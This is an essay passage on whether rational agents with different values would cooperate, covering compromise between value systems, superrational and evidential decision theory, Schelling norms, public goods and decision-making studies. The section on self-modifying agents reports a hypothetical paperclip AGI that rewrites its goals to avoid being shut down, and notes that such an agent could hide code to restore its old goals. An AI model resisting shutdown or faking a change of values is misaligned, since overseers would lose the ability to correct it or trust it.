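Two agents might follow the same rules without caring about each other's aims, unlike Frank's merchant, who deals fairly with her partners because she has come to care about them. Bill and Rose gained by swapping caps because their tastes differed, and several writers think agents could settle much deeper disagreements in a similar way. Some think this could happen even between agents who never meet or communicate.

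### Trade between value systems

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements fighting for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, which would let the winner impose its values permanently, though the same reasoning applies to any winner-take-all contest. Suppose total victory is worth 100 to each side, total defeat is worth 0, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. The expected value of fighting is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for each side.

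The welfarists could offer a deal instead. They would remove 60 per cent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no larger animal needs. They would keep some of every species and add robots and computer simulations designed not to suffer. Tomasik supposes that each side might value this arrangement at about 60. If so, both should prefer it to fighting.

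The two 60s add up to more than 100 because the sides care most about different things. An ecologist who loves wolves and variety loses little by giving up billions of termites, and if termites suffer, those billions matter a great deal to a welfarist. The two sides would carry out the same plan while still disagreeing about whether to protect or prevent wolves' killing of deer.

The gains also depend on the balance of power. To illustrate this, Tomasik supposes that if the welfarists get an outcome worth A to them, the best the ecologists can get is

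E = 100 − A²/100.

The ecologists lose very little by making the first concessions. If the welfarists get 20, the ecologists still get 96, and if the welfarists get 50, the ecologists get 75. Many points on this curve are better for both sides than fighting. John Nash proposed calculating how much each side gains compared with fighting and choosing the point where the product of the two gains is largest. In the table, the welfarists' figure comes first.

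| Chances of winning a fight | Value of fighting | Nash's bargain (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 50, 50 | 61, 63 |
| 20%, 80% | 20, 80 | 34, 88 |

The welfarists get a much worse deal when they are weak, but it is still better for them than fighting.

Some agents have nothing to gain from such a deal. Suppose one wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and each values every extra one as much as the last. Each values a guaranteed half of the world's steel as much as an even chance of getting it all. Both could still gain if some design served both goals at once. Other agents might prefer to fight. Tomasik describes one that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If it won all the available matter, M, it could build a brain worth M², so an even chance of winning is worth M²/2. Half the matter for certain is worth only (M/2)², or M²/4. He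 thinks such agents are rare.

In practice, opponents often miss deals that would benefit both sides. In 2008 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities campaigning for and against gun control should cancel out equal parts of their budgets and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organization that arranges this. Each side may overestimate how much its campaigning achieves, and some donors may mainly want to show which side they are on. People also resist trading away what they hold sacred, and offering them money for it can make them less willing to compromise.

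Greater rationality would presumably reduce the overconfidence, but the sides would still need to trust each other, because whichever side won control could break the agreement. Tomasik describes the race for the first general intelligence as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. For a civilization spread over many galaxies, he suggests settling a mixture of the factions in every region so that each can keep the others in check. This protects the agreement only as long as no faction can overpower the rest.

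Trade also reflects only what the parties care about. The wild animals in the story benefit because a powerful movement wants to help them. If the ecologists' rivals had instead wanted the land for golf courses, the two sides could have reached an equally rational compromise that did nothing about the animals' suffering.

### Correlated choice

A trade needs some way to make offers and enforce them. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational players could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma without either. If both players are equally rational, know the same things and face the same payoffs, both will work out the right choice, so they will choose alike. This rules out the outcomes in which only one cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so he concluded that they should cooperate.

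Hofstadter called this superrationality. He tested it on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, they would have earned $57 each.

The players' choices can be linked simply because people who follow the same procedure in very similar situations are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions, as Gloor (2017) explains in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*. Two calculators of the same model will give the same answer to the same sum, even though neither affects the other. The players' situations have to match in whatever influences the decision, such as the payoffs, but not in irrelevant details such as the color of their buttons.

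Philosophers disagree about whether this link gives anyone a reason to cooperate. According to evidential decision theory, people should do whatever they would be most pleased to learn they had done, taking their choice as evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose Row thinks Column will make the same choice as him with probability p. Cooperating is then worth 3p to him, and defecting is worth 5(1 − p) + p, or 5 − 4p. He should cooperate if 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, which is true when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

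According to causal decision theory, Row should consider only what his choice will cause. Column is in another room, so nothing Row does can affect her choice, and he still scores more by defecting, whatever she does. A causal decision theorist can agree that Row's cooperation would be excellent evidence that Column will cooperate too, but thinks it is a mistake to choose an action for the evidence it provides. Similarly, people who have no appointment with a heart specialist are healthier on average than people who do, but a man with chest pains won't improve his heart by cancelling his appointment.

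An evidential decision theorist can reply that the man already knows about his chest pains, so cancelling would tell him nothing new about his heart, whereas Row's choice may be the best evidence Row has about Column. She can add that two people who reason as she does will get 3 points each, while two causal reasoners will get 1 each. The causal theorist answers that anyone who cooperates with a cooperator would have scored 2 more points by defecting, and that the superrational players were lucky to have partners who cooperated.

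Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, supports Hofstadter's conclusion in some cases. On this view, agents should choose as if they were setting the result of their own calculation for everyone who performs it. Column should therefore cooperate if he decides by the same calculation as Row, but defect if their choices tend to match for some unrelated reason.

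The three theories of rational choice differ on what counts as a means, so defining rationality as choosing suitable means to one's ends doesn't settle this dispute. Whether more rational agents would cooperate in Hofstadter's game depends on which theory is correct.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) extends superrationality to agents who have different values and can never communicate. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many beings who think about these problems much as we do. Suppose we care about what happens where they live. Taking their values into account in what we do here makes it more likely that they take ours into account there.

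For example, suppose Ada wants the universe to contain as many trees as possible, and Bo, in a distant galaxy, wants it to contain as many cathedrals as possible. A year's work produces either one tree or three cathedrals on Ada's stony planet, and either three trees or one cathedral on Bo's fertile one. The universe gains one tree and one cathedral if each works for their own goal, and three of each if each works for the other's. Ada gives up one tree by building cathedrals. If her choice to do so is evidence that raises the probability that Bo is planting trees by d, she can expect 3d more trees from him. On the evidential theory she should build cathedrals if d is more than one third, but on the causal theory she should plant her tree, since she cannot affect what Bo does.

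People who accept the argument should therefore not simply pursue their own top priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* recommends that they look at everything the cooperating value systems favour and do whatever they have a comparative advantage in. Alternatively, they can work on things that nobody ranks first but many value systems approve of. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which uses a later name for the idea, states that by doing things that are good for agents like us, we learn that they do things that are good for us. The same reasoning weakens the case for campaigning for one's own values against everyone else's, since doing so would be evidence that agents elsewhere are campaigning for theirs.

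The hardest part is estimating d. Ada and Bo have to want different things and still reason so similarly that her choice is strong evidence of his. Even among people who accept superrationality, many may reason too differently from one another to meet this condition. Ada also has to guess what Bo values, and she will never find out whether she guessed correctly.

Correlated choice gives a selfish agent a reason for restraint that secrecy doesn't weaken. If Glaucon's two ring-owners were tempted to rob each other, and both were evidential reasoners who thought alike, each would have a reason to hold back even though he was invisible. But neither would have this reason to spare the stallholders, who have no rings and so don't face the same choice. Robbing a stallholder is no evidence that the stallholder will rob anybody.

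### Norms that different minds could work out

Ada would have an easier task if she only had to work out general rules that almost anyone would accept. The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that civilizations with no contact could reason their way to such rules, and that the most likely ones concern boundaries. Cell membranes, skin, fences and national borders are all boundaries. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. "Ask before you enter my home" is a norm of this kind, unlike "copy this season's fashions". Beings need boundaries to exist and function, so very different beings could see the point of respecting them.

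When Critch first made this argument, he didn't claim that everyone would follow such norms. People often violate one another's boundaries, and he strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover the norms and obey them. One reader, Wei Dai, asked why civilizations would adopt norms when they could combine their goals into one and pursue that. Critch replied that they would need norms to do this safely. They would have to agree on how to combine their goals, and on how to deal with any civilization that had exaggerated its desires to get a bigger share.

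A later essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026), proposes a way to work out which norms very different minds would select. It uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a Schelling point, the option people pick when each tries to match the others' choice without communicating. Suppose you have agreed to meet a friend in Paris tomorrow, but all the phones stop working before you choose a time or place. Many people would go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because they would expect their friend to do the same. The Schelling point depends on who is choosing, and one Parisian who read the essay would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame.

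We can turn any multiple-choice question into a game of this kind. Critch defines the Schelling version of a question, for a given population, as asking which answer would be most common if each member answered with little or no communication and it were common knowledge that everyone was trying to give the most common answer. If someone asks you whether Asia is big, you may wonder what they are comparing it with. But if you had to give the same answer as a large group of strangers, you would confidently say yes.

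For moral questions, he imagines the broadest possible population, beings from every kind of successful civilization. These beings share no history, so they must rely on considerations that could occur to anyone. He also keeps the questions modest, so that calling stealing bad means only that it counts against a plan, which may still be justified overall.

He defines stealing, roughly, as taking resources across someone's boundary without permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument that the answer would be "bad" has five steps:

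1. Anyone who makes plans and stores resources needs some of their arrangements to remain stable. Stealing disrupts these arrangements, so most civilizations, weighted by population, would probably develop some norm against it.
2. It is hard to imagine a civilization that openly holds that stealing is good. Its members would have to spend heavily on guarding their resources, and long-term plans would keep failing. The exceptions are contrived, such as a civilization with no separate parts.
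3. Intelligent beings who think about the question will notice that the case against stealing is short and general, while the case for it is not.
4. Since they are all trying to match each other, each will expect the others to have noticed this too. That makes "bad" the obvious answer to give, and the more confident they are that others will give it, the more reason they have to give it themselves.
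5. So "bad" would be the most common answer.

The fourth step makes the agreement in the game stronger than the agreement outside it. Suppose only 60 per cent of these beings disapprove of stealing. If the other 40 per cent can work out that most disapprove, they should also answer "bad", because they are trying to match the majority.

The definition of stealing makes the conclusion easier to reach, since hardly anyone will favour something that by definition upsets everybody's plans. Critch accepts this and says the basic argument has to be simple if very different minds are all going to think of it. But the definition also excludes stable predation and parasitism, because everyone involved knows what to expect. A lord who has taken a third of every harvest for as long as anyone can remember might not be stealing either. His peasants are in the same position as Column in the unfair but stable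 arrangement described earlier, where each player knew what the other would do.

A reader raised another objection, that a civilization happy to rob outsiders could agree that stealing is "bad" but think the question lumps together two different things. Asked about insiders and outsiders separately, its members may expect everyone to agree that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch replies that theft between groups is still theft at the next level up, where the groups are members of a larger system that does better if they trade than if they fight. He accepts that some human groups would give the answers the reader describes. He also thinks that people forced to choose might well agree that it is better to steal from outsiders than from insiders.

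This reply is convincing when the groups depend on one another. Two villages that share a river have good reason to see themselves as members of a larger system. But a civilization that has conquered its planet and met nobody else isn't yet part of any larger system that its thefts could harm. Another reader pointed out that laws are harder to enforce on a larger scale, which may be why nations have found it harder than neighbours to stop robbing each other.

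Wei Dai doubted that other civilizations would find the question about stealing worth asking. He often shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back their resources without asking them. He imagined a civilization run this way, where countless agents serve one central superintelligence. Asking permission would only waste time, so its members might approve of "stealing" or have no use for the concept. Critch answered that he had not started from human morality. He had been studying boundaries in general, looked for an ordinary word for taking things across them without consent, and found "stealing". He added that his thought experiment stipulates that everyone is answering the same question. That is a fair defence, but it leaves open how many civilizations would ever have a reason to think about the question.

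Critch stresses that even if everyone knew the answer, they might not act on it. He has known communities in which people who had to match each other's answers would all have said that premarital sex was bad, although most of them were having it. He claims only that agents with goals have some reason to respect such norms, because doing so can attract more partners and avoid the continuing burden of having enemies. When one reader said that he would rather follow his own considered morality, Critch called this reasonable and asked only that he take these norms into account.

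These are much the same reasons that Hobbes gave the Foole, and they have the same limits. The coherent Caligula could easily work out that "bad" is the answer to give about torture. He could then give that answer and carry on torturing people, unless he needed allies who objected to it, in which case he would have a reason to stop or at least to hide what he was doing.

### Agents that change their own values

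So far each agent has changed its conduct but kept its original aims, which can be hard to do. Tomasik observes that people who adopt a compromise for practical reasons sometimes come to see it as right in itself. Some agents might change their aims deliberately, like Bostrom's agent that makes keeping its promises one of its final goals.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It realizes that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would probably realize that it would break the promise as soon as it was safe to do so. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want, and later makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change. The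 change serves the original goal because the machine will make more paperclips if the programmers leave it running.

Miller and colleagues describe an exception to Bostrom's point that agents have reason to protect their final goals. They argue that an agent will usually change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of what it wants. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treated it, so it would keep its goals. A machine with a few strong rivals would probably make some changes.

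Fierce competition could change agents' values drastically. Suppose that many agents need the same scarce resources, have the same technology and can't agree to limit their competition, and that any agent that falls slightly behind its rivals dies. Each devotes a fraction p of its concern to being the kind of agent others will treat well, and the rest to its original goal. If a higher p brings in more resources, agents with a lower p will die out, and the survivors will have to keep raising theirs until it is close to 1. Their values as well as their conduct might then become nearly the same, even if none of them had ever thought about what is good.

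Their shared values might include loyalty to allies, since agents prefer allies who care about loyalty. But competition rewards influence over other agents, and an agent can gain influence by making itself ruthless as well as by being kind. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and will get nothing unless they agree. An agent that has visibly made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, though two such agents will get nothing. Wanting revenge even at a loss to oneself can deter attackers, as in Frank's example of the spiteful briefcase owner. Miller and colleagues also describe a possible equilibrium in which some agents are aggressive and others passive, so that the aggressive ones get their way.

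An agent that changes its values can also end up pursuing goals it would originally have opposed. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that allies with a thumbtack maximizer. To build trust, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Because both now value thumbtacks, they calculate that peace will produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. They agree, and the former paperclip maximizer starts ridding the universe of paperclips. Both of its changes were voluntary and rational by the values it held at the time. It could have prevented this outcome by making its first change on condition that any later change also serve its original goal, but potential allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

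Self-modification also doesn't solve the problem of faking that Gauthier's constrained maximizers face. An agent might hide code in itself that would later restore its old goals. Its partners would know this was possible and look for evidence that is hard to forge.

Miller and colleagues challenge only a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which intelligence and goals can combine more or less freely in every environment. They accept the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. Their argument therefore limits which rational agents can survive in a hyper-competitive world, but it doesn't rule out a Caligula with no serious rivals.

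Sandberg and Fabiano (2017), in *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, simulated what would happen if a whole population could choose how much to care about others. They had in mind drugs that might one day alter people's social preferences. Each of the 100 agents had its own mixture of attitudes towards its own gains and those of others. A selfish agent valued only its own gains, an altruist valued only the other agent's, and a prosocial agent valued both equally. Some agents were competitive and wanted others to do badly, and some wanted everyone to do badly, themselves included.

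The standard simulation ran for 5,000 rounds. In each round, every agent played ten games against randomly chosen partners, usually with random payoffs. The researchers recorded what each agent gained and how satisfied it was by its own standards. Agents then shifted their attitudes partway towards those of others who seemed to be doing well, with a 1 per cent chance of a random change.

When agents could survive no matter how little they gained, the population became either mostly prosocial or mostly what Sandberg and Fabiano call sadomasochists, who wanted everybody to do badly and were very satisfied when everybody did. Both states were stable because the agents in them wanted compatible things. Competitive agents can't all be satisfied, because each wants the others to lose.

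The second state nearly always collapsed when the researchers removed the 5 per cent of agents with the lowest actual gains after each round and replaced them with agents who had typical human attitudes. Replacing them with copies of randomly chosen agents gave very similar results, so the collapse does not seem to depend on adding typical humans, who are already mildly prosocial. The size of the threshold is a more serious problem, because Sandberg and Fabiano think the realistic figure for modern societies is below 5 per cent and quite possibly below 1. With a threshold near 1 per cent, the population became a shifting mixture of prosocial and sadistic agents.

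Making the agents more sophisticated had little effect on their attitudes. Agents that chose the action with the best average result ended up with much the same attitudes as agents that calculated an equilibrium. They became prosocial mainly because they copied successful agents and because the poorest disappeared.

But Sandberg and Fabiano also considered a single agent who looks ahead and asks which attitudes would best serve its present ones. Among people with typical human attitudes, a selfish agent would on average gain more by becoming more prosocial or altruistic. An altruist would do more good by giving some weight to its own gains. A prosocial agent could not do better by changing. If the other agents' attitudes were random, a selfish agent would have reason to become an altruist, then to become selfish again, and so on, and only the prosocial agent would have no reason to change.

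This is probably the most direct support so far for the idea that a rational agent would choose to be nice, though the result depends heavily on which other agents are present. With the payoffs used above, an agent that values both players' points equally will always cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and a selfish partner will defect, taking 5 points and leaving it with none. When Sandberg and Fabiano had their whole population play prisoner's dilemmas, it alternated between periods of mostly cooperation and mostly defection. The agents in the model also knew each other's attitudes perfectly, so none could gain by pretending to be prosocial.

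The model also had no rival groups. Sandberg and Fabiano note that groups whose members cooperate closely tend to be the least cooperative towards other groups. They cite the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who modelled human evolution using estimates of Palaeolithic group size and food sharing and found that cooperation could have evolved only together with hostility to outsiders. This suggests that a population that was kind to everyone would lose to any it met that was kind only to its own members.

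## What rationality does when values are widely shared

Sandberg and Fabiano's simulated agents became prosocial by changing what they wanted. But rational people could do more good than irrational ones even if nobody's values changed. If most people already wish others well, those who are better at getting what they want will mostly use that skill to help. Knowing more chemistry helps both doctors and poisoners, but there are far more doctors. Rationality would then correlate with good effects because of what this population happens to want, and we could infer nothing from the correlation about what reason requires.

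### Competence multiplied by concern

A simple model illustrates when we should expect this, though nobody has measured the quantities in it. Suppose each person has some competence, c, and gives some weight, w, to other people's welfare. The weight is positive for someone who wants others to do well, zero for someone who doesn't care, and negative for someone who wants to hurt them. A person's effect on others is c × w.

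Suppose also that c and w are independent, so that knowing how competent people are tells us nothing about how kind they are. The covariance of competence with effects is positive if more competent people tend to have better effects, and negative if they tend to have worse ones. Writing E for the average over the population, it is

Cov(c, cw) = E[c²w] − E[c]E[cw].

Because c and w are independent, we can take E[w] out of both terms:

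Cov(c, cw) = E[w](E[c²] − E[c]²) = E[w] × Var(c).

The variance of competence is positive if people differ in competence at all, so the covariance has the same sign as the average weight.

Imagine 100 people, of whom 90 have a weight of +1 and 10 have a weight of −5. The average is (90 − 50)/100 = +0.4, so more competent people do more good on average. If 80 have a weight of +1 and 20 have a weight of −5, the average is (80 − 100)/100 = −0.2, so more competent people do more harm on average, although four in five wish others well. With these weights, the average becomes negative when more than one person in six is malicious.

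Now suppose that half of the kind people and half of the malicious ones have a competence of 1, and the rest have a competence of 3.

| Population | Average effect of the less competent half | Average effect of the more competent half |
|---|---|---|
| 90 kind, 10 malicious | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| 80 kind, 20 malicious | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Even in the first population, the correlation between competence and good effects is only about 0.1. A competent kind person does 3 units of good, while a competent malicious one does 15 units of harm, so competence is a poor guide to what any particular person will do. Education that raised everyone's competence by 1 would add 90 units of good and 50 of harm. The population would be better off overall, but the malicious people's victims would be worse off.

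These results depend on competence and kindness being independent. If all ten malicious people in the first population were among the 50 most competent, the more competent half would have an average effect of −0.6 and the less competent half an average of +1. But if Aaronson is right that learning tends to improve people's goals, competence would be more strongly associated with good effects than the model implies.

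The model also leaves out side effects. In the model, a selfish person has a weight of zero and so affects no one, but a selfish grocer still feeds the street and a selfish burglar still robs it. Whether competence makes selfish people more useful or more dangerous depends largely on whether honest work pays better than theft. People also respond to each other, so a competent detective reduces the harm a competent burglar can do. The average weight also depends on whose welfare is being considered. The same hundred people might wish their neighbours well and want a rival town destroyed, and making them more competent would then help their neighbours but put the town in greater danger.

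### Two kings who both want Milan

People can have the same values without giving any weight to each other's welfare. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Immanuel Kant repeats a remark attributed to Francis I of France about his rival, the emperor Charles V, that he wanted just what his brother Charles wanted, which was Milan. Kant was making fun of the idea that, because everybody wants to be happy, the pursuit of one's own happiness could be a universal moral law.

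Two kings, Francis and Charles, each want to rule Milan. They want the same kind of thing, but they can't both have it. If they instead wanted the same state of the world, such as a Milan free of plague whoever ruled it, their aims wouldn't conflict, though they could still disagree about how to achieve it and who should pay. Philosophers call a goal like freeing Milan from plague agent-neutral, because we can describe it without saying whose goal it is, and a goal like ruling Milan oneself agent-relative. Becoming more rational might make the kings better at fighting or negotiating, but they would still be rivals.

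Nearly everyone wants many of the same things for themselves, but one person can have some of them without depriving others. One person's good health usually takes nothing from other people, and it may protect them from infection. When someone gains a friend, so does the other person. People can make money by selling others what they want or by cheating them. Status is more competitive, since only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. More rational people will therefore do others little harm by pursuing health and friendship, but they can rise in rank only if others fall.

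### Do good decision-makers get what most people want?

If being rational helps people get what they want, and nearly everyone wants health, money and friends, then more rational people should on average have more of all three. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) developed a test of how well people make decisions and compared people's scores with what had happened in their lives.

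In one task described in UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, participants choose between saving 600 of 1,200 endangered animals for certain and a 75 per cent chance of saving 800. They also choose between options described as losses, because a consistent person's choices shouldn't depend on the wording. In another task, they say whether they would keep eating a big dessert they had ordered if they were full after a few bites. Other tasks test whether people know how much they know, whether their probability estimates are consistent with each other, whether they can apply a rule for choosing a DVD player, and whether they can predict how many of their peers think it is sometimes OK to steal, but no task tests whether a person's goals are good.

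The participants also said which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, from bankruptcy to blisters from sunburn. Most outcomes counted only for people who could have experienced them, so missing a flight counted only for people who had taken a plane. Scores on the test correlated .29 with avoiding bad outcomes and .61 with a standard test of abstract reasoning.

In *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015) reanalysed the data from 360 people in Pittsburgh, outcome by outcome. On average, people in the lower-scoring half on decision-making competence had experienced 32.3 per cent of the negative outcomes possible for them, compared with 24.8 per cent in the higher-scoring half. The gap was much wider for some outcomes than for others, and a few outcomes were more common in the higher-scoring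 half.

| Outcome | Lower-scoring half | Higher-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Had to leave a rented home before the lease ran out | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| Quit a job after a week | 23.2% | 2.6% |
| Developed type 2 diabetes | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| Threw out food that had gone bad | 88.1% | 91.3% |
| Had more than $5,000 of credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% |

Poverty explains part of the difference. Poorer participants tended to score lower on the test, and they also had less money to fall back on when something went wrong. When Parker and colleagues took age and social class into account, the correlation between competence and bad outcomes shrank from −0.26 to −0.15. The relationship almost disappeared for bankruptcy but hardly changed for eviction, where each standard deviation of competence still went with about 70 per cent lower odds.

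Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) review later research in *Decision-Making Competence* and report that the relationship in the original data remained after controlling for intelligence as well as social class. In an 11-year study, people who scored well at 19 tended to score well at 30. Children's scores at 10 or 11 also predicted problems in their relationships two years later, which is some evidence about friendship. But a third factor, such as a stable home, could be improving both people's decisions and their lives. A better test would be to teach some people to make better decisions and see what happened to them. This should be possible, since a high-school history course that examined the decisions of historical figures raised students' scores.

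Not every study has found a relationship. Geisler and Allwood (2015), in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, gave most of the test to 90 Swedish police investigators. After they allowed for age and gender, the scores explained only another 6 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction and 5 per cent of the variation in everyday hassles, neither of which was statistically significant. Among 111 social workers, no single task correlated significantly with avoiding bad outcomes.

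These samples could easily have missed a modest relationship. They were small, and only 15 per cent of the invited social workers completed the survey. Everyone in them had a professional job, so they probably varied less than the Pittsburgh sample. Geisler and Allwood also removed six outcomes that seemed unsuitable for social workers, including infidelity, unplanned pregnancy and a night in jail, which had all shown large gaps in Pittsburgh. Satisfaction with life is also an imperfect measure of success, because people who achieve more may expect more.

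The list of bad outcomes measures success only for people who want roughly what most people want. In Pittsburgh, 34.9 per cent of the lower-scoring half had cheated on a partner of at least a year, compared with 7.2 per cent of the higher-scoring half. The researchers count this as a sign of poor decisions, but some of the people who cheated may have got what they wanted. For people with common aims, the evidence suggests that good decision-making helps a little with money, housing and health, but there is much less evidence that it helps with friendships.

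### Rationality as winning

In April 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander disagreed about how much rationality helps people succeed. They were writing on LessWrong, a forum about how to reason better. *Rationality is Systematized Winning* (Yudkowsky, 2009) defends Yudkowsky's earlier remark that "rationalists should win".

Yudkowsky had been thinking about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that has been right 99 times out of 100 has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one. But if the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, people who take both boxes get $11,000 on average,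 while people who take only the closed box get $990,000. Yudkowsky thinks that when supposedly irrational people systematically and predictably do better, we should reconsider what we call rational. A causal theorist would reply that the predictor is rewarding people for being predictably irrational.

Several readers objected that a rational choice can turn out badly. Someone who spends his savings on lottery tickets and wins has still made a foolish decision. Yudkowsky partly answers this with the word "systematized", since nobody wins lotteries systematically. In 2023 he added that how much people are winning is a check on how rational they can claim to be. This check seems fair only among people who started with similar advantages. In Pittsburgh, poor people were much more likely to go bankrupt than richer people who made decisions equally well.

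If "rational" means whatever wins, rational people win by definition, and the interesting question is which habits of thought help. Six days later, *Extreme Rationality* (Alexander, 2009) asked how much the formal study of reasoning helps, beyond what an intelligent person with some knowledge of science already has. Alexander agreed that being ordinarily sensible is enormously better than being completely irrational, but he guessed that the correlation between this further training and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1. Someone had asked the forum's members how the training had benefited them, but only a handful replied, and few of the benefits were practical.

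Alexander offers several explanations, the most important of which is weakness of will. He thinks most people are limited by willpower, much as a chemical reaction stops when one ingredient runs out, however much there is of the others. People may also reason badly about politics or religion but perfectly well about their own business. Much practical skill doesn't come from explicit reasoning; a good pool player, for example, doesn't solve equations before each shot. Success also depends on many other things, including height, social skills and clothes.

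He then recorded each of his conscious decisions for a few days, noting whether he had used any special techniques and whether he had followed through. He hardly ever used the techniques, and when he did, he often didn't follow through. One reader replied that people could still improve a lot, because they spend years training for a well-paid job without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it.

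Neither writer had much data, but their views are easier to reconcile than they appear. The Pittsburgh study compared people across the ordinary range, where Alexander expected reasoning to matter, and found a modest relationship. We can learn little from it about the benefits of advanced training. If Alexander is right about willpower, competence in the model above has to include carrying out decisions as well as making them, because working out the best way to help the poor doesn't help them unless someone acts on it.

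Winning in Yudkowsky's sense is still only instrumental. A Caligula who tortures more people by planning more carefully is winning too.

### When people want the same thing and don't get it

People who are good at pursuing their own goals may still fail to achieve a goal they share. Yudkowsky's *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* (2009) describes a fundraising appeal he sent to several mailing lists for a non-profit. People immediately posted reasons not to give. Others donated, and some told him privately that the appeal had finally moved them to act. But none of the donors told the mailing lists, so as far as each could tell, nobody else had given anything. At the synagogue Yudkowsky had attended as a boy, by contrast, people called out their pledges from their seats, and those with objections raised them at another time.

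He blames a culture in which intelligent people show their independence by objecting and feel embarrassed to agree. They have learned to find faults in an argument, but not to act together once they are persuaded. He compares them to an army in which every private knows strategy and ignores orders because he has a better plan. Such an army would lose to ignorant soldiers who obeyed orders. In his view, people who do worse after learning more must be using their knowledge badly, because they could always have acted as they would have without it.

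This is one man's account of his own appeal, and people who didn't want to give may have been right about the organization. But it shows how people who support a cause can all believe that hardly anyone else does. The remedy is also easy, because the donors only had to say publicly that they had given.

Speaking up is not enough when each person would rather let others pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Once such a good exists, everyone who wanted it is satisfied, whether or not they helped pay for it.

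In the essay's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with simulations of herself, which only she values, or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilizations. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of simulations of herself at 1 and any galaxy of flourishing civilizations, whoever owns it, at 0.001. Each owner then gets 1 if everyone chooses simulations, but 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 if everyone chooses civilizations.

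If all the owners choose civilizations, each is a thousand times better off than if they all choose simulations. But an owner who switches from simulations to civilizations gives up 1 and gains 0.001, whatever the others do. If all the others have chosen civilizations, she gets 1,000 by joining them and 1,000.999 by keeping her simulations. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a million players. The owners share values in both ways, because each wants simulations of herself, as each king wanted Milan for himself, and they all want the same civilizations to exist.

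Forethought also works through a version with more ordinary needs. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000. A person who spends $x on basics such as food and $y on simulations, in a world that spends $g on the shared good, has a utility of

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g.

Another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025, the value of a dollar of simulations, once a person has spent $400 on basics. Without coordination, everyone therefore spends $400 on basics and the other $9,600 on simulations, because a dollar for the shared good adds far too little to be worth it. But if everyone agrees to match everyone else, giving up $1 brings $10 billion of the shared good, which is worth 0.05, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. People then stop buying basics at $100, where another dollar also adds 0.05, and spend everything else on the shared good.

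| Who owns the money | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505 when they coordinate, although nobody becomes less selfish. Coordination would achieve nothing here with fewer than five billion people, because each person values simulations five billion times as much as the shared good.

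Getting everyone to pay is difficult even with contracts. Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on themselves, and a contract makes every signatory pay $1 if at least 900 sign. With 900 signatures, each signatory pays $1 for something worth $9 to her, but she would rather be one of the 100 who don't sign. Forethought calculates that if everyone is equally likely to sign, and each is indifferent between signing and not, the contract takes effect only about a third of the time. Requiring all 1,000 signatures would remove the temptation to stay out, but one confused or stubborn person could then block the agreement.

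Greater rationality would help with confused and stubborn people. If everyone were perfectly rational and their preferences were easy to read, an organizer could offer a contract that took effect only if everyone signed, and expect everyone to sign. But a person who foresaw this could change her values so that she no longer cared about the shared good. The organizer would then leave her out of the contract, and the others would pay for what she used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The organizer could respond by promising to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, but would have to make that promise before they changed their values.

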